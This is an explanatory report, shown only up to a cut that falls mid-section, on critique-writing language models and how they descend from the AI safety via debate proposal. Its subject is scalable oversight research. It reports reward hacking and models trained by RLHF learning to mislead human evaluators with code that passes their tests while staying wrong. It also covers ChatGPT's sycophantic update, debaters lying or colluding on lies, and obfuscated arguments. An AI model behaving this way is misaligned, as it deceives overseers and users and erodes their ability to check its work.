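# Critique-writing language models and their descent from AI safety via debate

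## How human feedback trains language models and why evaluators miss flaws

A critique-writing language model, or critic, points out specific flaws in an answer that another model has written. The critique is for whoever judges the answer, usually a person and sometimes a weaker model. AI safety researchers developed critics because companies train language models largely on judgments of the models' outputs, and the people who make those judgments miss flaws.

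Critique-writing language models descend from a 2018 proposal to train AI systems through debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. OpenAI built critics for summaries in 2022 and for code in 2024, and critics now review code in everyday software work. This report traces which parts of debate's theory these systems kept, which they dropped, and what happened when researchers restored the dropped parts in 2025 and 2026.

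### Training on ratings

A language model is first trained to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to teach it to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

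In the first step, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts here. In the second, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and the contractors rank them. From these rankings, over some 33,000 prompts, the researchers train a reward model: a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The number has to predict human choices. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

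P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores therefore mean a coin flip, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

In the third step, the answerer, which is the model being judged, writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the answerer to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates these answers, which makes the method affordable but also means the answerer can learn to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The method still works very well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

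Best-of-N is a way to use a reward model that takes less compute and leaves the answerer unchanged. The answerer writes N answers, the reward model ranks them, and the user gets the top one.

Some tasks don't need human judgment because a program can check a sum or run a full set of tests. Where no such check exists, developers still depend on a judge, which can be a human or a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant without human labels for harmful content, using a short list of principles and a model's comparisons. In *Lecture 7* of a course on RLHF, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI preference costs under a cent. Lambert reports that AI feedback eventually became the default, although leading labs still collect human preferences and guard them closely. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are much less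 noisy than human labels but much more biased. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists AI judges' biases toward answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own outputs.

AI judges miss flaws too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on material containing 145 planted and verified errors. With ordinary prompts, the models caught only a small fraction of them. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify what they read roughly doubled the number they caught. Both models are well behind today's best, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform. But the improvement suggests that much of the problem was that the models weren't checking for errors.

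### How a missed flaw becomes a rewarded flaw

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced its code critic, CriticGPT, gives a small example. The task is to write a Python function that takes a path and opens the file only if it is inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's function expands the path to its full form and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". A rater might test it with /safedir/notes.txt, which it opens, and /etc/passwd, which it refuses, and conclude that it works. But the function also opens /safedir_private/keys.txt, which is outside the folder, because that path starts with the same characters.

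Now suppose the rater compares this program with a longer one that does the check properly. Both pass the rater's two tests, but the flawed one is shorter and reads more cleanly, so the rater picks it. The reward model trains on that choice and many like it, and comes to give neat prefix checks a higher score. The answerer then trains against the reward model and writes more of these insecure checks, even though every step worked as its designers intended.

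Researchers use the term reward hacking for when a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, which it can do without intending to. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, and Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that optimising hard against a proxy first improves the real objective and then makes it worse.

Researchers saw this in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an earlier project on Reddit posts. The raters tended to like longer summaries, and the models drifted to the longest length allowed. The researchers also varied a penalty that keeps the answerer close to its starting point. When they optimised too far, the summary of a post by a man wondering whether 28 is too old for gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and got worse. Best-of-N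 has the same weakness. For OpenAI's *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), researchers used one fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained a second, the proxy, on its labels, so that they could measure the gap between the two. In a plot of best-of-N from *Lecture 9* of the same course, the proxy's score keeps climbing while the fixed model's "gold" score flattens and then falls.

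Reward hacking that produces gibberish is harmless because anyone who reads the output will reject it, but it is dangerous when readers accept the flawed output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small open models with a common RLHF pipeline and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage and ten minutes to judge each solution to an algorithmic programming problem, for which they could write and run their own tests.

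For the programming task, Wen and colleagues first studied how people check code and found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues then built a training reward to imitate such an evaluator. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, and 0 otherwise.

After training, evaluators approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. On the reading task, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but afterwards they could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests.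 They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic.

These numbers warrant caution because the models had about 7 billion parameters, evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the programming reward was a crude stand-in for a person. Still, that reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The most telling result comes from a control in which Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models did get better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem is therefore the gap between the reward and the truth, not reinforcement learning itself.

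Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal.

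### The problem of scalable oversight

Better raters with more time would catch the /safedir bug, but overload is only part of why evaluators miss flaws. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported that the work overwhelmed them. OpenAI also observed in its CriticGPT announcement that ChatGPT's remaining mistakes become more subtle as the model becomes more accurate. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation of RLHF, since a model may come to know more than any person available to rate it.

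Scalable oversight refers both to the problem of judging AI outputs that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided and to the methods that address it. The term's meaning has shifted, as two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) show. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were writing about systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Spending more on raters eases the first problem but does little for the second. *Comprehension Audits* also finds no documented case of a leading lab using a scalable oversight method in production, although OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to bring critics like CriticGPT into its rating work.

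One response is to let models help with the judging. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a general plan to train a model on a simple assisting task whose results people can judge, then use that model to help people judge something harder. The assisting task in the paper is writing critiques. For the file function, a critic would point out that a folder with a similar name gets past the check, and the rater, who had been about to approve the program, would test it with such a folder.

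### Checking a flaw and finding one

All such assistance assumes that checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it. RLHF itself relies on an older, related assumption. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It noted that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can take as much work as answering the question, but that evaluation becomes easier than answering if the user also asks for an explanation. Critics require the further assumption that the judge finds it easier to evaluate the critique than to evaluate the answer alone.

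Checking a critique of the file function is clearly easier than finding the flaw alone, because the function is correct only if it behaves properly for every path, and one failing path is enough to show that it is flawed. A rater working alone has to search an endless set of paths or understand the code well enough to reason about all of them. A rater with the critique only has to try the path it names. Saunders and colleagues used a purer version of this problem as a test task. The answerer assigns true or false to the variables of a logical formula made up of many clauses, all of which must come out true, and a critique names one clause that comes out false. A judge must check every clause to accept the answer, but only the named clause to reject it.

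The assumption that a critique is easier to check than the whole answer may fail for research. Suppose the answer is a long report on whether a training method is safe, and the critique reads, "the experiments, taken together, do not support the conclusion." No single line settles that, so the judge has to weigh the whole report, which is the work the critique was supposed to reduce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers "fuzzy" research tasks of this kind and concludes that it is unclear whether existing proposals for scalable oversight work on them. OpenAI acknowledged a milder form of this difficulty with CriticGPT, which dealt with errors that can be located in one place, although real mistakes can be spread across an answer.

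A critic can also report a problem that does not exist, known as a hallucinated bug. If it names a path that supposedly defeats the check, the judge can run the function and dismiss the complaint in seconds. If it only warns that the function "may be unsafe in some configurations", the judge must again search every case to rule it out. OpenAI found that its human trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. The assumption is therefore safest for critiques that are both true and specific, but the judge does not know in advance which ones are true.

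### Who speaks to the judge

In the file function example so far, an answerer wrote the function, a critic attacks it and a judge decides. Researchers also call the answerer the generator, the proposer or the policy. To test whether the critic helps, they need a baseline, such as a judge who sees only the program without the critique.

A harder comparison is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The judge would read the function and a confident account of how the prefix check keeps intruders out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. This design is meant as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert faces a single expert whose word they cannot trust. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses open consultancy, in which the model defends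 its own solution. The choice affects how to interpret the results, because the first kind of consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, while the second defends its own best attempt.

The answerer may also get to reply to a critique with a rebuttal. Here, the rebuttal might be that the server has no other folder whose name begins with "safedir", so the security hole exposes nothing. Even if true, that could be a poor excuse, since somebody may create such a folder next week. A rebuttal gives the judge more information, but it can also mislead the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes conditions without rebuttals, so that their effect can be measured separately from that of the first critique.

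## The 2018 debate proposal and its rivals

An answer, a critique and a rebuttal already make a short debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting such exchanges run for as many turns as needed and training both models on who wins. Language models at the time were far too weak to debate this way, so the paper is mostly theory.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two models, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

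1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

The game is zero-sum, so one side wins exactly what the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to choose whichever model "said the most useful true thing". Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched and lets the model improve by playing against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go and chess. People don't have to judge every game, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF. After training, the model can skip the debate and give its opening answer.

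The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is a bad signal for when to stop. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would not have considered the passport, and one who stopped a turn later would have ruled out Bali without knowing about the expedited service.

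Neither side tries to list everything relevant, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path through it. If Alice dropped Alaska halfway through and switched to Hawaii, Bob should win, since Bali was enough to beat Alaska. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas human debating contests penalise a team for leaving arguments unanswered. These rules keep debates short, and the path is still evidence about the whole tree because each side had an incentive to steer towards a better branch if it knew of one. Irving and colleagues compared this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate their moves but can see who won, and the winner is probably the better player.

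The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a false statement gives the opponent a winning reply, and training should make false statements rarer. They hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both models would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hoped that ordinary training methods would find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without any safety measures. They had not proved the central claim, and treated it as something to test in each setting.

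The debate game doesn't require anyone to lie, unlike the coin-flip version of consultancy. Experiments on debate often do assign one side to lie, but they do it to test whether the honest side wins. If an honest debater beats every liar, a model trained to win should end up honest.

### The ladder of problems

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require, to study how much a weak judge could achieve this way. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

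The table shows what such a judge can settle as the debate gets longer. Here, ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| Moves | What happens | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| 1 | Alice gives an answer x and the judge checks it | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | Bob objects to the answer with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| 3 | Alice replies to the objection with z | ∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) | Σ₃P |
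| As many as a polynomial in the question's length | Alice and Bob keep alternating | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In a debate with no moves, the judge can settle only the questions it can work out for itself. Irving and colleagues compared this to training a model on human-written answers. With one move, the judge can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a map has a round trip that passes through every city exactly once. The judge can check a proposed route by tracing it and counting the cities. Ordinary RLHF belongs to the one-move case, since the rater only has to recognise a good answer.

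In the file function example from the previous section, q is the request for a function that opens only files inside /safedir, x is the program, and the next move adds a path y. H runs the program on that path and returns 1 if it opens or refuses the file correctly. The formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) means that some program behaves correctly on every path. ChatGPT's program fails because H returns 0 when y = /safedir_private/keys.txt. Bob's job is to find such a y.

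Bob's move is a critique. In their introduction, Irving and colleagues imagined "a system trained to both give answers and point out flaws in answers", and a critique-writing model paired with an answering model fits that description. They added that a flaw might also be too hard to judge, because the claimed flaw could have flaws of its own that another model would have to point out, and so on. An answer followed by a single critique is therefore a debate that stops after two moves, and the critique helps only if the judge can check it unaided. If the judge can't, Alice's reply z might show that Bob hallucinated a bug.

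The formula covers every y, but a real critic comes up with only one or a handful. A valid failing path proves that the program is wrong. If the critic finds none, how far the program can be trusted depends on how thorough the critic was. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that Bob plays perfectly, so if he finds no failing path, none exists.

PSPACE, at the top of the ladder, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns, and the simulation of a physical process over an exponential number of steps. The paper proves that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge. The two-line proof uses the standard result that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a formula in which "there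 is" and "for every" alternate. In the corresponding debate, Alice picks the value at each "there is", Bob picks the value at each "for every", and H evaluates the end result.

Irving and colleagues called this an analogy. They didn't expect practical models to solve everything in PSPACE, and people are not error-free programs. The theorem does show that a weak judge need not limit which questions a model can learn to answer truthfully, provided the debaters play well enough.

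### Counting primes with a judge who can only add

The paper illustrates the theorem by counting prime numbers in a range far too large for the judge to search. The same method works on a small range, such as 1 to 16, which contains six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob says which count is false. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left.

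| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's split | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 primes | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 prime | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 0 and 0 | 9 |

At each step the judge only checks that Alice's two numbers add up to her previous claim, and at the end checks whether 9 is prime, so the judge never counts the primes. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. She could have put the error elsewhere, but when a total is false, at least one of the two numbers that add up to it must also be false, so Bob can trace the error to a single number. If she had said six, every split could have been true and Bob would have had nothing to challenge.

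Each round halves the range, so sixteen numbers take four rounds and a billion take about thirty. The debate replaces a billion checks with about thirty additions and one primality test.

Two features make this work, and real debates may lack either one. The first is that Alice commits to subtotals. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simpler model in which debaters can't make such claims and can only reveal facts about the world, one at a time. The judge in this model reasons perfectly but has limited patience. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater is able to reveal, the truth wins, because either side can reveal all of them. In a shorter debate, the error can be very large. For example, if the question is whether ten fair coins under a cloth show an even number of heads, the judge still knows nothing about the answer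 after the debaters have uncovered eight. If Alice had to state whether the number of heads is even in each half, as she does with the primes, the debate could narrow down where she lied.

The other feature is that Bob always knows which half is false. He can count sixteen numbers himself, but with a very large range he might be sure that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is. The theorem rules this out by assuming that he has unlimited computing power.

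The paper's one reported experiment used images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not otherwise see the image. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

### How honesty could lose

Irving and colleagues gave more than twice as much space to reasons for worry as to reasons for hope. One worry is that human judges tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's rebuttal may rely on premises that both models accept but the judge does not. Another worry is that many judgments combine several pieces of weak evidence, while a debate focuses on one. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. This works when the pieces combine in a simple way, as the prime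 counts do, but Irving and colleagues weren't sure that it gives the right result in general.

Some questions are too hard for the debaters themselves. A model should then be able to win by arguing that nobody can settle the question within the debate, but it has to win that argument against an opponent. Otherwise, it could avoid every difficult question by saying it doesn't know the answer.

Training could also make the debaters cycle between honesty and lying. If both models learn to be honest, they no longer encounter lies and may forget how to expose them, so a model that returns to lying wins for a while. Keeping a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles in other games, but no theory showed that debate would stabilize. A win-or-lose verdict also encourages a losing debater to try a desperate argument, whether a subtle truth or a misleading claim, because it is no worse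 off if the argument fails.

Debate pursues honesty by training models to be as convincing as possible. Irving and colleagues insisted on a zero-sum rule so that Bob gains by exposing Alice. Rewarding both models whenever both are honest would require someone to know what honesty looks like, which is what the debate is supposed to reveal. Without that knowledge, Alice and Bob could collude on a consistent pair of lies and both collect the reward.

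### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification was an earlier proposal of the same kind, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification later in 2018, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of the model and combining the results. The model then trains to predict the combined answer directly, which makes it slightly better, so the person can rely on it for slightly harder parts next time.

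To count the primes up to a billion, a person would ask one copy of the model about the lower half of the range and another about the upper half, then add the two numbers. At first the copies give nonsense, and the person can handle only tiny ranges unaided. The model learns to handle those, the person can then use its copies to count the primes in somewhat larger ranges, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person would say.

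Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A model trained by amplification learned them nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

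In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, since amplification with recursion of polynomial depth also solves exactly the problems in PSPACE. Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on human debates at OpenAI, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that the two methods are closely related. Barnes described debate as an efficient way to create an overseer who knows everything that the model knows.

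Amplification and debate differ in practice in who looks for weak spots. In amplification, a person, or a model that imitates one, chooses the questions, and a separate copy answers each of them with no stake in the outcome. In debate, an opponent looks for the weak spots. For the file function, a person splitting the task into questions might never think to ask about folders with similar names, while an opponent who wins by breaking the program has a reason to look for them. Irving and colleagues pointed out that amplification can gain this advantage too if the model that asks the questions is trained to expose inconsistencies in the answers, which makes it very close to a critic.

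A few months after the debate paper, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, a different method that also uses models as critics. It begins with ordinary training on human ratings, which produces a first assistant. That assistant helps people rate a second model's work on a harder task, the second model helps them rate a third, and so on. In one example, a model writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would be very slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train a model to do it using ratings. In another example, a model runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second model peer-reviews it.

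The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, the author model may write one that doesn't. Leike and colleagues suggested that one model could propose a list of things to check and another could criticise the list for omissions. They left open whether small mistakes by early assistants would lead to larger ones by later assistants, or whether training could prevent this. They also borrowed the ladder from Irving and colleagues, in which one model proposes x, an assistant responds with y, and the user judges x with the help of y.

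In the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike used code to illustrate the scheme. The bottom level consists of tasks that people can evaluate reliably by themselves. Writing an entire codebase is one level up, because people miss bugs in it but can confirm a bug that an assistant shows them. Sometimes the only proof of a bug is a complicated test, which may itself have bugs. The person then needs another assistant to check the test, which adds a level. Leike thought it was seriously difficult to know which level a task belongs to. A model that can identify the level more accurately than its supervisors could detect when a task is beyond what they can check and act without constraint.

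A critic that helps a rater fits all of these proposals, but they give different instructions for training it:

- In debate, the critic earns its reward by beating the answerer in front of the judge, and the answerer may reply.
- In recursive reward modelling, people rate how useful the critique is.
- In basic amplification, the model that raises questions imitates the questions that people ask.

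These differences affect which mistakes a critic is likely to make. If a critic is rewarded for winning, it benefits from a false complaint that the judge believes, so it needs an opponent who can answer. A critic trained on ratings benefits from whatever raters find helpful, which may include nitpicks that make it look thorough. A critic trained to imitate people may overlook what people overlook. The schemes can overlap, however. Leike and colleagues mentioned that their models could be copies of one model playing against each other, which would make their scheme very close to debate.

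### What happened when people debated

Since the models weren't ready, Barnes, Christiano and others had people play all the roles between 2019 and 2021, mostly on tricky physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered the discussion away from their weak points and used vague terms whose meaning they could change later. The researchers responded with a stricter format that limited each round to one disputed claim. They also added a form of cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate that doesn't know what has happened since. These changes helped, but in *Debate update* Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error without either side knowing where it is.

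They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a huge number that is not prime. The honest debater shows that a standard test identifies it as composite and proves that the test is sound. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. One of those two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without locating the factors. This is the prime-counting game, except that Bob can't tell which half is wrong. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains an error somewhere.

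Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, since the honest side might persuade the judge that the proof is much easier to check than the factors are to find. But as far as they could tell, someone could construct a similar argument for every physics question they had studied, and those arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters can verify. A critic has the same limitation, because it can't point out a flaw it can't find.

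Leike was less worried about this problem. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he replied that an assistant could explain how the primality test works, and people could accept its result as evidence. If a model offered only an intuition, the assistant could point out the missing evidence, and people would reject the work even if it was right. He accepted that rejecting correct work could be a loss, and that recursive reward modelling won't work well on tasks where evaluation is no easier than doing the work. His optimism came partly from OpenAI's 2022 critique models, which had helped people find flaws in summaries. He wrote that this result had made him much more hopeful about recursive reward modelling.

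Those involved later said that plain critiques were what the models of the time could manage. Leike guessed that little debate research had appeared because language models weren't good enough for much beyond writing critiques, and because few researchers wanted to run more toy tasks or human-only experiments. Christiano's main regret was that work on splitting up tasks with GPT-3 had been premature. In 2022 Irving, who had moved to DeepMind, told Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he still hadn't implemented long debates with many rounds. He had also come to think that the original rules were wrong to keep the judge silent until the end, since people need to ask questions and say what they currently believe. Irving said that debate, in the most general sense, is just models critiquing themselves. He was fairly confident that future systems would do that, and less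 sure about everything else about debate.

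## The 2022 models that criticised summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique short summaries, to find out whether people who read the critiques notice flaws they would otherwise miss. The summary's writer could not reply to the critiques. The models made Leike more hopeful about recursive reward modelling.

### One model for six tasks

The answers were topic-based summaries, which cover only what a passage says about one topic. Contractors, known as labellers, wrote over 6,000 questions, with answers, about more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web pages, mostly news. Saunders and colleagues asked them for questions that a keyword search would not answer. Labellers typically also added a question about a topic the passage never mentions, to which the right response is that there is no answer.

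One passage is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself instead of giving orders. The narrator goes adventuring with him and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The question is a request to summarise the story's setting. The table lists the six tasks the model learned, with the paper's example for each.

| Task | What the model reads | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
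| Answer | Passage and question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom with a good and active king |
| Say whether an answer is flawed | The above and an answer | Yes |
| Critique | The same | "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game" |
| Judge a critique | The above and a critique | Yes, the critique is valid and helpful |
| Refine with a critique | The same | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |
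| Refine directly | Passage, question and answer | A better answer, without the help of a critique |

A single model learned all six tasks, so it was an answerer, a critic and a discriminator, which predicts whether an answer is flawed without identifying the flaw. For the two yes-or-no tasks, Saunders and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as a flaw score for each answer and a helpfulness score for each critique. The scores mattered because the model always wrote a critique when asked for one, even if the answer was perfect.

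Most of the tasks start from something a model has written, so Saunders and colleagues collected their data in rounds. They first trained a model only to answer questions. Labellers rated its answers, critiqued them and often wrote a corrected answer to go with each critique. The researchers then trained a new model on all of this data, and it produced 8 to 16 critiques per answer, which labellers marked as helpful or unhelpful. By the end, the training set for topic-based summaries contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of critiques.

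Labellers had to keep each critique to one problem and avoid vague complaints such as "This answer could be better". They graded the problem's severity on a four-level scale from minor to critical, with each level meant to be about twice as bad as the last. They also recorded whether the answer left something out, got something wrong or was badly written.

The model learned all this by imitating what labellers had written, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Its training therefore neither rewarded it for convincing a judge nor penalised it for false critiques. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeller would have written. Its advantage over a labeller is that it can produce eight critiques in moments, some of which may point out things that a person reading quickly has missed.

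### Eight critiques beside the answer

In the main experiment, labellers saw a question, an answer and a passage longer than those in the training set, and wrote as many different critiques as they could. They had no time limit, but Saunders and colleagues asked them to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the best model, minus any duplicates, ranked by helpfulness score, highest first. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

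Each answer was written by the best model, by a labeller answering honestly, or by the same labeller writing a misleading version with a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers worked on each type of answer with and without help, which made six conditions. Each question went to six labellers, one per condition, none of whom had seen the passage before.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
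|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which labellers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the misleading answer's author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers with the model's help found about 50% more flaws. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. This suggests that the content of the critiques helped, and that labellers weren't just looking harder because they had a list. The extra flaws were mostly minor, and mostly omissions, though labellers also found more major and critical flaws.

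Critiques did not much change how long labellers took. In an earlier trial, labellers spent about 6.3 minutes per answer whether they saw eight critiques or none, but they found an average of 1.31 flaws per answer with the critiques and 0.74 without. With four critiques, they found 1.06.

### Why the flaws had to be planted

The first two rows of the table would look just as good if the critic had misled people. Suppose a labeller sees eight complaints about a sound summary and believes three of them. The number of flaws "found" goes up and the rating goes down, as they would if the complaints were true. Asking a second labeller doesn't reliably solve this, since the same complaints may convince that person too.

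A planted flaw avoids this problem because its author knows it is there. In one misleading answer about government bodies in Azerbaijan, the author wrote that the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by "the judges and ministry staff". The passage gives the ministry no authority over judges. The labeller who worked alone complained only that the answer left out some duties, while the labeller with help adopted a model-written critique that identified the false claim. When labellers find planted flaws more often, they are getting better at finding real flaws.

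The people who wrote the misleading answers also checked every other critique of them. If labellers had been accepting bad critiques, the share of valid critiques should have dropped, but it stayed nearly the same. That share was not high to begin with, since the writers rejected more than a quarter of the critiques that people wrote without help.

The planted flaws are limited evidence because people wrote them to deceive other people, and a model's own errors may be of a different kind. Even with help, labellers missed more than half of the planted flaws, in passages that take minutes to read. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the results, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), that summaries are not difficult for people to evaluate and take only about ten minutes each. The experiment therefore tested whether critics help people who are capable but hurried, and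 could not test whether they help people judge work that is beyond them.

Saunders and colleagues also did not show that the model's critiques lead to better verdicts. RLHF usually learns from comparisons, and they had first tried to help labellers choose the better of two answers, using the combined judgment of five unassisted labellers as the truth. Critiques written by people made a statistically significant difference. The model's critiques produced gains too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers dropped this design because it needed far more labelling. They also did not train an answerer on the assisted ratings, which would have shown whether the extra flaws were worth finding.

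The labellers' verdicts on critiques were noisy too. For an answer about a story set in a world with an eighth day, the model generated one critique saying that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" and another saying that it "should mention the Transitioners". A labeller marked the first as helpful and the second as unhelpful. When labellers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they ranked answers. This is some evidence against the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers, but it does not refute it, because people can agree that two complaints are true and still disagree about which matters more.

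### Larger models and harder answers

Critics will remain useful only if they keep up with the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues tested whether they do by having each of five increasingly capable models criticise its own answers.

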